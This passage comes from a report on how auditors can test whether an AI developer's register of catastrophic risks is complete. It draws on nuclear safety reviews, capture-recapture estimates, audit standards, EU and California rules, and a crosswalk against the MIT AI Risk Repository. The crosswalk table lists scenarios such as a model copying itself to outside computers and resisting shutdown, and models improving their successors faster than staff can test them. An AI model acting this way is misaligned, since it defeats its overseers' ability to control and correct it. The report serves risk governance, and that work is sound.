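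Lewis and colleagues distinguished between failing to think of an accident sequence and dropping one because it seems too improbable. Dropped sequences can add up to a significant risk, and so can risks dropped from a register. If a company leaves out 50 scenarios because each has a yearly probability of only 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of them happens can be as high as 0.5% a year. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to doubt that the study's dropped sequences added up to little, but they did not verify this. They remained unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed as little as the study had concluded.

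The reviewers disagreed about how much was missing from the study. In the three years since its publication, nobody had found a new accident sequence that doubled or tripled the estimated risk. American reactors had also built up several hundred reactor-years of relevant experience, enough to set an upper limit on the rate of core melt that was less than 100 times the study's estimate. Some reviewers therefore reasoned that a large unlisted danger should have begun to produce warning events, and none had appeared, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. They concluded that unlisted sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. Others had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could give such confidence for a system as complex as a nuclear plant.

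The NRC accepted the group's findings, according to its *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Policy Statement on Reactor Safety Study* (1979). The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, had also reviewed the study and was less worried. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study probably overestimated the risk, and at worst underestimated it by a factor of less than four. Even a factor-of-three error would exceed the Lewis group's threshold for significance, although the industry figure covers all errors, not just missing sequences.

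In March 1979, six months after the Lewis report, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread what was happening. The Reactor Safety Study had already identified small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect these findings. In that respect the accident resembles the cases in the previous section where an organisation recorded a risk and did not act on it.

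The reviewers' argument from experience is much weaker for AI. Suppose a developer has gone five years without a catastrophe. Even if the true probability of a catastrophe were 45% a year, there would be a 5% chance of such a record, so the record alone rules out very little. The developer's models would also have changed a great deal in that time, which makes the early years a poor guide to the later ones.

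Current US guidance treats completeness largely as a question of scope. In Regulatory Guide 1.174 (revised 2018), the NRC says it is "difficult (if not impossible)" to determine how much an unanalysed item contributes to risk. A plant operator seeking approval for a change can extend the analysis, accept a stricter limit or argue that the missing items are not significant for the decision.

This argument can be weaker when the safety margin is larger. For some changes, the operator must show that the total frequency of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If the analysis gives 0.9 in 10,000, an omitted contribution one-ninth as large would take the plant to the limit. If it gives 0.1 in 10,000, the omitted contribution would have to be nine times as large as the analyzed total. The operator can also design the change so that it does not affect the parts that the analysis omits.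 Similarly, an AI developer that has not studied what its model could do with open internet access could withhold that access.

In a companion guide on uncertainty, NUREG-1855, the NRC separates gaps that analysts know about from those that nobody has recognised. For a known gap, analysts can make a pessimistic estimate and check whether the result is still small. This doesn't work for an unrecognised gap, so the NRC relies on other protections, such as safety margins. Its newer reactor rules also require defence in depth, which the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations) defines as two or more independent and redundant layers of defence that compensate for uncertainties. Under § 53.250, those uncertainties include limits in knowledge and modelling.

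An auditor of an AI risk register can use this division. For known gaps, the auditor can ask the company to list what it left out and why. For unrecognised hazards, the auditor can check whether the company has controls that would work without a description of the hazard, such as releasing a model in stages or being able to shut it down quickly. The company could record these controls under an entry for unidentified hazards. That entry should be in addition to specific ones, whereas in the Welsh register the term "disruption event" replaced them.

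The nuclear approach also depends on a numerical limit. Collman and colleagues examined five AI companies' frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk. Without a limit, it is hard to say how large an omission a company could tolerate. Collman and colleagues also want developers to estimate the risk from unknown hazards, even if the number is a guess. The estimate would at least show how confident a company is, and the company could revise it as evidence came in. An auditor could examine the reasoning behind the number but could not confirm that it was right.

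### Estimating what two searches missed

If two teams search separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many risks both missed. This method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch and count the marked ones. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

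Suppose two teams list catastrophic scenarios for the fictional developer. Team A lists 24 and Team B lists 20, with 12 in common. Team B has therefore found half of Team A's scenarios. If it has also found half of all the scenarios that exist, its 20 are half of the total, and the total is 40:

24 × 20 / 12 = 40

Together the teams have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different scenarios, so about 8 are missing from both lists. The developer's register has only six catastrophic entries, but one entry can cover several scenarios. The auditor would still have to check how many of the 32 the register covers.

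The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. A common variant of the formula that corrects for small samples gives a total of 39, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 48. The teams have already found 32, so the number still missing could be from zero to about 16.

The result also depends heavily on the overlap:

| Scenarios in common | Different scenarios found | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
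|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 48 | 14 |
| 12 | 32 | 40 | 8 |
| 16 | 28 | 30 | 2 |

The calculation assumes that Team B is no more likely to find a scenario because Team A found it. This assumption fails if the teams think alike. Suppose there are 40 scenarios, of which 30 are familiar to specialists and 10 are so strange that neither team would think of them. Team A finds 24 of the familiar ones and Team B finds 20. By chance alone, they would have about 30 × 24/30 × 20/30 = 16 in common. The formula then gives a total of 30, which is correct for the familiar scenarios but leaves out all the strange ones. Since the teams found 28 different scenarios between them, the estimate is that 2 are missing, when 12 actually are.

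This is a serious weakness in an audit of novel risks, because unprecedented hazards are the most likely to be among the ten strange ones. Using teams with different backgrounds reduces the problem, provided neither team sees the other's list before both are final. Teams that never meet may still think alike if they draft their lists with the same chatbot.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of biologists and the other of computer security experts, they might have only 4 scenarios in common. The formula would then give 120, mostly because the teams divided the subject between them. Matching is another source of error, because two teams may describe the same blackout so differently that the auditor counts it twice. If the auditor missed 2 of the 12 matches this way, the estimate would rise from 40 to 48.

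Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected the same document. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on data from real inspections. They found that with too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough and the estimates could be much too low. They recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. A 2004 review by Håkan Petersson and colleagues found that most of the software research had evaluated the method, and that experience of using it in practice was still needed.

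Software engineers can check their estimate of remaining defects against later testing and use, which reveal many of those defects. Risk auditors may have nothing to compare their estimate with when the missing risks are catastrophic scenarios. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that little is missing, though a high one is still a good reason to keep searching.

Even a correct estimate gives only the number of missing scenarios, not their severity. Teams that have found 32 of 40 scenarios may have found much less than 80% of the risk, since the worst scenario may be among the other eight. Similarly, Collman and colleagues point out that an attacker who looks for weak spots can defeat a security defence that covers 99% of them.

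### Do categories create false confidence?

A developer that sorts its risks into a taxonomy may mistake a complete set of categories for a complete set of risks. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, warn that taxonomies will most likely miss some risks. Ziosi and colleagues, citing them, add that a taxonomy with no empirical data behind it may give a misleading sense of completeness. This concern applies to catastrophic risks from AI, which lack such data.

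The danger is greatest with broad categories. One common scheme divides catastrophic AI risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of economic, political and social forces. Almost any AI disaster would fit somewhere in this scheme, so a register with one entry under each heading would look complete even if it lacked most of the scenarios that matter.

Koessler and Schuett nevertheless strongly recommend taxonomies, because a company without a structured approach will probably miss even more. Combining categories can also expose gaps. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind sorted published accident scenarios by technical cause (a system learned to exploit a flawed objective, learned the wrong goal despite a sound one, or both) and by whether the catastrophe came from one power-seeking system or from several systems interacting. They found no published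 scenario for two of the six combinations, both involving several systems. A company that finds such a gap can check whether a risk belongs there, though the gap alone doesn't show that one exists.

Koessler and Schuett do something similar with a classification of global catastrophes by the system affected, how the harm spreads and why prevention fails. Its creators mentioned AI only as a weapon. Koessler and Schuett combine their categories in a new way to derive a scenario in which the food supply relies completely on AI and breaks down because people trust the machines too much.

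They advise companies to keep at least two complementary classifications of catastrophic risks and to review them regularly, for instance every three or six months. Using two helps when one has a category that the other lacks, but it helps less if the same small group of researchers influenced both, since both may then miss the same risks. Besides reading the scenarios under each heading, an auditor can ask the company to explain every combination it left empty.

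## The standards and rules an auditor can test against

An auditor who reports a missing entry has to explain why the company should have had one. The explanation is more convincing if it rests on a published standard, a law or the company's own policy than on the auditor's opinion. Auditors call these benchmarks criteria. Most criteria for risk registers require a process for finding risks but don't specify which risks it should find, so a company can meet them and still have a poor register. The main exception is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names four risks that every signatory has to cover.

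### Rules for internal auditors

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, sets rules for the auditors themselves. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) took effect in January 2025 and use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

Standard 9.1 requires the head of internal audit to consider how the organisation identifies and assesses significant risks. It lists four key areas: reliable information, effective operations, protection of assets and compliance with the law. The risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon fits none of these areas well unless a law covers it.

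Standard 9.4 requires the head of internal audit to base the audit plan on a documented assessment of the organisation's strategies, objectives and risks, and to repeat that assessment at least once a year. If the plan omits a high-risk area, the board must be told why. This disclosure helps only with areas that someone has already rated as high-risk.

Standard 13.2 requires auditors, in each audit, to identify the potentially significant risks to the objectives of the activity under review. Fraud is the only type of risk it requires them to consider specifically. The board of an AI developer could use the internal audit charter, which sets out the auditors' mandate, to make catastrophic harm to outsiders a second compulsory topic.

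Under the same standard, auditors who identified the relevant risks in an earlier audit only have to review and update that assessment. This saves time in a payroll department but is dangerous at a company whose products change every few months. A team that ran a chatbot at the time of the last audit might now run agents that can alter the company's own code, and an auditor who starts from the old list could easily overlook the new hazards.

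Standard 13.4 is probably the most useful for auditing completeness. Auditors must judge whether the board and senior management have set adequate criteria for the activity. If the criteria are inadequate, the auditors must identify better ones in discussion with the board or management. An auditor can therefore object to the definition of risk behind a register as well as to its contents, although the people who chose the definition have a say in replacing it.

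The IIA also issues Topical Requirements, which are compulsory minimum standards for audits of particular subjects. The first, on cybersecurity, took effect in February 2026. KPMG (2026) lists three more, on third parties, organisational behaviour and organisational resilience, but none on AI. The IIA's AI Auditing Framework is not compulsory. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) describes new tools to support it.

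### COSO's framework and its 2026 guidance

Companies often organise their risk management around a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a body funded by five American accounting and audit associations. The current version is *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017). Its principles 10 to 14, reproduced in a University of Montana overview, cover the work that goes into a register. A company identifies risks that affect its strategy and business objectives, assesses their severity, ranks them, chooses responses and develops a "portfolio view" of all its risks together.

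The portfolio view is useful for catastrophic risks because several entries may depend on one control. Suppose the fictional developer uses the same filter to block requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. If someone bypasses the filter, all three risks rise at once, and a reader would not learn this from any single entry. An auditor can ask whether anyone has looked for such connections.

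None of these principles specifies which risks a company should list. COSO describes enterprise risk management as "more than a risk listing" and warns against treating it as a checklist. An auditor who cites principle 10 can therefore criticise how a company searched for risks, but needs another source to show that a particular risk belongs in the register.

COSO has since published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), which addresses organisations that use AI, for example to match invoices or forecast demand. For each use, it recommends assessing how threats such as bias, invented facts and prompt injection (malicious instructions that manipulate a model) could prevent the organisation from achieving its objectives. These are mostly risks for AI customers, so a frontier developer that took its list of risks from this document would omit most catastrophic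 ones.

Two of its recommendations are still useful to a developer. Companies should keep "living risk registers" that they update whenever models or configurations change, without waiting for an annual review. They should also ask "what if" questions about each use of AI and document the resulting scenarios, which auditors can use as evidence.

Another recent COSO paper could work against completeness. In *From Guidance to Action*, Luttenton, Samp and Stone (2026) argue that registers and heat maps (coloured grids of likelihood and severity) often take a lot of effort without affecting any choice. They propose keeping only work that improves a decision, speeds up its execution or clarifies what changes when conditions change. Entry 57 would pass this test, because its threshold rule can stop a release. A hazard that the company neither measures nor controls might not affect any decision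 this year, so a manager who wanted a shorter register could use the test to delete it. The advice makes more sense for the board's papers because, as Luttenton and colleagues rightly point out, directors with half an hour to prepare can't absorb a long list.

### ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO 31000 gives general guidelines on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies them to AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these and related standards with the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The standards describe how to search for risks but do not specify any, while the frameworks mostly specify a few risks and give little detail about the search.

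Under the ISO approach, a search for risks should cover the sources of risk, possible events and outcomes, effects on individuals and communities, and the limits of the company's knowledge. ISO/IEC 23894 adds that organisations should collect public information about comparable systems on the market. An auditor can test this by asking which incidents involving competitors' models the risk team reviewed and what it concluded from them.

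Limits of knowledge deserve particular attention in an audit of unprecedented hazards. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found that the frameworks tend not to mention these limits, even though catastrophic AI risks are highly uncertain. Some frameworks call the company's process "holistic" without explaining what that involves. An auditor could ask the risk team to list the questions it could not answer when it drew up the register, and treat an empty list as a probable sign that the team did not look hard enough.

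Both documents are guidance, so a company cannot be certified against either. It can be certified against a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work overall. This certificate is some evidence of an orderly process but very little evidence that the list of risks is complete.

### Harm to the company and harm to other people

The IIA and COSO, like ISO 31000, define risk in terms of an organisation's objectives. A company whose only objectives are revenue, growth and release dates can therefore leave a danger to outsiders out of its risk register and still apply the definition correctly.

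A catastrophe would often ruin the company that caused it, through lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, so the danger would enter the register anyway. But the company's loss cannot exceed what it owns. If the fictional developer is worth $50 billion, an accident that caused $100 billion of damage could bankrupt it, and so could one that caused $10 trillion. The two are equally severe for the company's objectives, though the second does 100 times as much damage. The company might also lose nothing if nobody could trace the harm to its model, which is quite possible if a terrorist secretly used the model to design a pathogen.

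Supporters of the objectives-based definition can point out that ISO 31000 includes effects on communities in risk identification, and that the IIA counts serving the public interest among the benefits of internal auditing. COSO's 2017 framework also covers whether a company's strategy fits its mission. Some AI developers have a stated mission to make AI safe or beneficial to humanity. At such a company, an auditor can argue that mass casualties would defeat the most important objective, and then check whether the risk team considered the mission or only the business plan.

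Safety standards such as ISO/IEC Guide 51 and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices, avoid the problem because they define risk in terms of harm. Guide 51 is for the committees that write safety standards, so a company cannot breach it. An auditor can still propose its definition of risk under Standard 13.4 if the company's own is inadequate. The EU's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which settles the matter for the models it covers.

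### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to identify risks in two ways.

They must always include four specified systemic risks:

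- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, in which a model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. A signatory first lists risks that could be systemic, including risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on information about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It then analyses the characteristics of each risk, such as how quickly the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it, and decides which risks are systemic. It must develop scenarios for each systemic risk.

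The first duty allows an auditor to find a gap without arguing about probabilities. The fictional developer has entries for biological misuse, chemical misuse, cyber offence and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation or for radiological and nuclear weapons. If it has signed the Code, both omissions are findings unless it has covered these risks in another document. The company may think that its model adds little to the danger from nuclear weapons, but it must still assess the risk and can make that case in the assessment.

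The second duty requires a process, so the evidence is the working papers. An auditor can ask for the initial long list of risks and the company's reason for dropping each one it removed. If the long list contains only the four specified risks, the company probably did not search. If it contains 30 risks and the company dropped 26 of them in one afternoon without giving reasons, the search may have been real, but the auditor cannot check the decisions. Even a careful process will miss a hazard that never reached the long list.

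Gomez and colleagues explain that Commitment 8 of the Code requires a signatory to define and document who is responsible for assessing whether its processes for identifying and controlling systemic risk are adequate. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The Code does not specify whether an internal audit function or an outside firm does the work. An auditor can ask who holds this responsibility and read their latest report to the board. The report should cover how the signatory identifies risks, since a review of only the controls on known risks would not meet the commitment.

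Many frontier developers have signed the Code, though others can comply with the Act in a different way. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could fine them from August 2026. Omitting a specified risk from the register could therefore have legal consequences.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious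 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Entry 57, in which criminals use a model to break into a power grid, may fall outside this definition. The clause on cyberattacks applies if they give the model a target and leave it to work alone, but it does not seem to apply if they direct the model closely, because the attack then has human oversight. A developer that used SB 53 as its only test of what belongs in the register could drop the closely directed version, even though people die in both, and would have no reason to list large-scale manipulation at all.

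The word "foreseeable" also makes the definition hard to apply to unprecedented hazards, because a company that never looked for a hazard may later claim that nobody could have foreseen it. But SB 53 does not require the harm to be probable, so a developer cannot exclude a catastrophe merely because it is unlikely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this with New York's proposed RAISE Act, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

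The law does not require a company to keep a risk register or to commission an independent audit of one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. The framework is therefore a legally binding criterion, but its value to an auditor depends on what the company wrote. According to Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 framework considers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A company could follow such a framework and still leave out a severe hazard that nobody yet knows how to measure.

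SB 53 also requires documents that an auditor can compare with the register. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If a summary describes a danger missing from the register, the company has told the state about a risk that its own directors may not know of. Staff can be another source, since the law protects whistleblowers inside AI companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

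*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, reviewed the law a year after it passed. Under the approach it describes, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, a regulator has limited ability to notice when a company's list of risks is incomplete.

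### Audit plans that start from the register

The risk-based internal audit method that Gomez and colleagues describe is circular as a test of completeness, because it plans the audit from the register that the audit should be testing. An audit planned this way can miss risks that are absent from the register and skip risks that are scored much too low. At Macondo, BP's engineers had rated the loss of well control as "medium", so such an audit might well have skipped it and left the rating unexamined.

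The IIA anticipates part of this problem. It recommends that internal auditors independently validate the key risks in management's system, and that they rely on management's information only if they have concluded that the risk management process is effective. But both sentences say "should", so neither is a requirement, and validating the risks that management found does not reveal the ones it missed. In the same guidance, the IIA accepts that auditors with limited resources may have to rely more on management's risk assessments. Auditors at AI developers are likely to be in this position because suitable auditors are scarce.

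Two other practices can worsen this circularity. The Standards give a shared risk register as an example of good coordination between internal audit and other reviewers. Sharing one avoids duplicate work, but it also removes a separate list that could have exposed gaps in the first. According to IIA Belgium's *Topical Requirements for internal auditing* (2026), a Topical Requirement applies when its subject is in the audit plan, comes up during an audit or is part of a later request, so it has no effect if nobody has thought of the subject.

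An auditor can look for risks missing from the register by starting from a list of what the company does. The Standards call a list of everything internal audit could review an "audit universe". The head of internal audit can build one from the organisation chart, the inventory of models and the records of computing use, and add the register's entries afterwards. Suppose the fictional developer has 25 teams and the catastrophic risks in its register concern nine of them. The auditor would ask which of the other 16 work with powerful models, and might find a team that lets an unreleased model operate laboratory equipment. If no entry covers an accident there, the auditor has found a gap that ranking the register's 60 entries could not have revealed.

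Auditors can still reasonably plan most audits from the register, because much of the known danger lies in the listed risks, and a weak filter behind entry 57 is worth an auditor's time. But a company could reserve a fixed share of the work for searches that start elsewhere. If its auditors have 500 working days a year, a 10% share would be 50 days. Outside auditors need a similar precaution, because they too will tend to think in the company's categories once they have read its register. They can write down the risks they expect to find before they open it.

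### Criteria for an audit of completeness

| Criterion | Evidence to ask for | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit has judged the risk management process effective before relying on the register (IIA) | A dated evaluation; the auditors' own list of key risks | Hazards missing from both lists |
| Risk includes harm to people outside the company (Guide 51; AI Act) | The definition in the risk policy; the consequences named in each catastrophic entry | Whether anyone searched for such harm |
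| The search covered sources, events, effects on communities and limits of knowledge (ISO 31000; ISO/IEC 23894) | Working papers; incidents reviewed at other companies; a list of unanswered questions | Whether a competent search would have found more |
| The register changes when models change (COSO) | Release dates set against the register's change history | Hazards that the company overlooked from the start |
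| The four specified systemic risks are present, with scenarios (EU Code) | The entries and the scenarios behind them | Every other risk |
| The company searched for further systemic risks (EU Code) | The first long list; reasons for each risk dropped | Hazards that never reached the long list |
| The register covers catastrophic risks as California defines them, and agrees with the company's reports to the state (SB 53) | The published framework; incident reports; summaries on internal use | Smaller disasters, and those that happen in ways the law does not name |

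## Comparing a developer's risk list with outside repositories

An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the register with lists of AI risks that others have compiled. The EU's code lists four risks that every signatory must cover, while the longest of these lists has more than 1,700. The comparison takes little effort and doesn't require access to a model, but it can only reveal hazards that somebody has already published, and a good result is easy to misread.

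### The main reference lists

The largest list is the AI Risk Repository, a public database at MIT. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built it by searching for documents that sort AI risks into categories, following citations, and asking experts what the search had missed (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). They kept 43 documents from more than 17,000 records and copied out each risk as the source described it. By March 2026 the database held 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

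The database classifies these risks in two ways. One classification records the cause: whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, whether it is intentional and whether it happens before or after a model's release. The other records the type of hazard or harm, which makes it more useful for a register. It has seven domains, such as misinformation or malicious use, divided into 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues started from a taxonomy of language-model risks that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, and revised it until it covered the risks they had collected. The original had no suitable category for failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems or competition between developers.

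In 2024 the average document in the database mentioned only 34% of the 23 subdomains it had then, and the best covered 70%, according to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that three updates had added 31 documents by December 2025, including papers on robots and on AI systems that run scientific experiments. The database has also gained a 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. The best document now covers 20 of the 24 subdomains, but the average document still covers only 8. An auditor who tests a register against a single published list will therefore probably be using a list with large gaps.

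AIR 2024, a taxonomy by Yi Zeng and colleagues, takes its 314 detailed risk categories from eight government policies and 16 company policies rather than from research. It is good for checking whether a register covers the uses that companies already forbid, but it will lack any hazard for which nobody had written a rule. IBM's AI Risk Atlas sorts risks by whether they arise in training data, in the use of a model, in its output or in non-technical matters such as governance. It is mainly for businesses that build or use AI, so it would help more with the fictional developer's product harms than with its catastrophic entries.

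The shortest list comes from the industry itself. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI developers whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a growing consensus on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. It considers a frontier safety framework especially valuable for risks with four features:

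- The model adds danger beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.
- The harm could be severe and large, for example many casualties or tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could be immediate or irreversible.

These tests suit a document about emergencies, but they can exclude important hazards from a register. A harm that builds up over ten years might not pass the last test until it is too late to reverse. The Forum also advises developers not to become "overly speculative", which is reasonable but gives a company an easy way to dismiss an unprecedented hazard.

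### Building the crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that matches a company's risk categories with those of an outside list. Before choosing the lists, the auditor should ask which ones the company used to write its register, because a register that began as a copy of the MIT list will match that list. At least one of the auditor's lists should be new to the company, and for a Forum member it should not be the Forum's own. The auditor should also record the version of each list. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database's current web page, numbers fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons as 4.3, but the paper reverses them, so matching by number would put entries in the wrong place.

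Next, the auditor has to match the repository's scope to the register's. The MIT list includes "governance failure", in which regulation does not keep pace with AI, but a company might reasonably leave this out of a register of risks from its own models. Scope also differs between companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the frameworks of NVIDIA and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing solely on catastrophic ones.

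The level of detail matters as much. The fictional developer's 60 entries can't match 1,725 risks one by one, and nearly any register would cover the seven broad domains. The 24 subdomains are workable for a first comparison, and the auditor can then compare the most dangerous ones in more detail.

The auditor also needs a rule for what counts as a match. A sensible rule is that an entry's description must fit the subdomain's definition, including the harm, and not just share a keyword with it. An entry about lawsuits over a biased hiring tool would not match "unfair discrimination" unless it mentioned the people who were turned down. The MIT categories overlap, so one entry can fit several subdomains. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant one. If the auditor let each entry count several times, a few broadly worded entries could appear to cover most of the list.

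Two people should then build the crosswalk without seeing each other's answers. Suppose two auditors compare the fictional register with the 24 subdomains, and each finds matches for 15, but not the same 15. They agree that 13 have a match and 7 have none, and they disagree about the other 4, so their agreement is 20 of 24, or 83%.

Part of that agreement could be luck. If both had handed out 15 matches at random, they would still have agreed on about 53% of the subdomains. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this by dividing the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

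(0.83 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.64

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.64 is decent but still reflects some disagreement. The auditors should also check where they disagree, because two of the four disputes here concern subdomains that could involve a catastrophe.

In one of these disputes, the first auditor had put automated AI research under AI systems that pursue their own goals, while the second had put it under dangerous capabilities. They choose dangerous capabilities because its definition mentions AI development. In the other, the first auditor had matched "loss of human agency" with an entry on users who trust a chatbot too much. They drop the match because the entry describes individual users who follow bad advice, not people handing over important decisions to machines. They settle the remaining two disputes the same way, keeping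 one match and dropping the other, and end with 15.

Some disagreement over how to classify risks is normal. Slattery and colleagues had one person classify each risk, discussing cases with the team where necessary, and have not tested whether outsiders would sort risks the same way. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the language model GPT-4o sorted the repository's risks into the seven domains, its classifications matched the MIT team's for 83% of them. Many of the mismatches involved risks that fit two domains equally well.

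A language model could serve as a third reader, but relying on one alone would be risky. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 governance documents against its list of subdomains and found that the model tended to overrate coverage when a document contained governance language. Risk registers are full of such language, so the same error in an audit would hide gaps.

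Finally, the company has to give a written reason for every subdomain without a match. Some reasons are easy to accept, such as that the risk is covered in another document the auditor can read. Others need more thought. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Cohere explicitly left out radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves. It argued that studies of these dangers had immature methods and often lacked a clear theory of how the harm would happen. Weak studies justify low confidence in an estimate, but they don't show that the risk is small. The company could make a better argument by using test results to show that a particular model lacks the relevant abilities.

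An exclusion also needs a date, the name of the person who decided it, and a condition for reopening it. Otherwise an exclusion that was justified for one model may remain in force for a much more capable successor.

### The fictional register against 24 subdomains

The fictional register matches 15 of the 24 subdomains, or 63%, nearly twice the average for the published documents in the MIT database. Nine of the matches come from its nine product harms, which include discrimination, toxic content, false information and fraud. Two come from operational entries, one on private data that a model might reveal and one on the environmental impact of data centres. The other four come from the six catastrophic entries.

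The result is worse for the most severe risks. Before opening the register, the auditor marked eight subdomains as potentially catastrophic, and only four of them have a match in it.

| Potentially catastrophic subdomain | Matching entries | Scenario to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Biological misuse; chemical misuse; cyber offence | A group uses a model to make and release a pathogen |
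| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Theft of model weights | A hostile state steals a model and removes its safeguards |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Loss of control | A model copies itself to outside computers and resists shutdown |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Automated AI research | Models improve their successors faster than staff can test them |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | None | A government uses a model to find and silence its opponents across a country |
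| Loss of human agency and autonomy | None | Officials hand vital decisions to AI systems until nobody can take them back |
| Power centralization | None | A small group uses exclusive access to a powerful model to seize control of a state |
| Multi-agent risks | None | Trading agents from several companies react to each other and bring down a payment system |

Six catastrophic entries cover only four subdomains because three of them fall under the same one, cyberattacks and weapons. The register is detailed about misuse by criminals and terrorists but contains nothing about misuse by governments or harm from many AI systems acting together. Someone who read only the six titles might miss these gaps, since each title describes a serious danger.

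The other 16 subdomains have 11 matches, or 69%. An auditor should report the two groups separately, because the overall figure of 63% obscures the weakness in the part of the register that matters most for this audit.

Choosing these eight was a judgement, because the database has no scores for severity or likelihood. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has surveyed experts on which risks would do the most severe harm, but an auditor still has to decide which of them are relevant to the company. Someone who also marked competition between developers and governance failure as potentially catastrophic would find 4 matches out of 10. Auditors should settle their choice before they see the register, so that they can't adjust it to make the company look better or worse.

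The count also misses gaps within a subdomain. If the company deleted its entries on biological and chemical misuse, the count would still be four of eight, because entry 57 on cyber offence would keep the subdomain matched. The comparison therefore needs a second, more detailed pass. The definition of the weapons subdomain includes seven types: cyber weapons, autonomous weapons, high-yield explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The register covers three of them.

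For each gap, the auditor then considers the company's reason. Suppose the company argues that power centralization is a political matter for governments. This may be a fair reason to exclude inequality between countries, but the company decides who gets access to its own best model, so it can prevent a few executives or officials from secretly gaining control of it. On multi-agent risks, the company might reply that it tests every agent before release, but those tests would not show what happens when thousands of its agents interact with those of other companies.

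### How few risks the published frameworks cover

Outsiders can't build such a crosswalk for a real AI company, but two organisations have systematically examined the companies' frontier safety frameworks.

In the December 2025 study that quotes Cohere's reasons, SaferAI's researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. One researcher made a first assessment of how the companies identify risks, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

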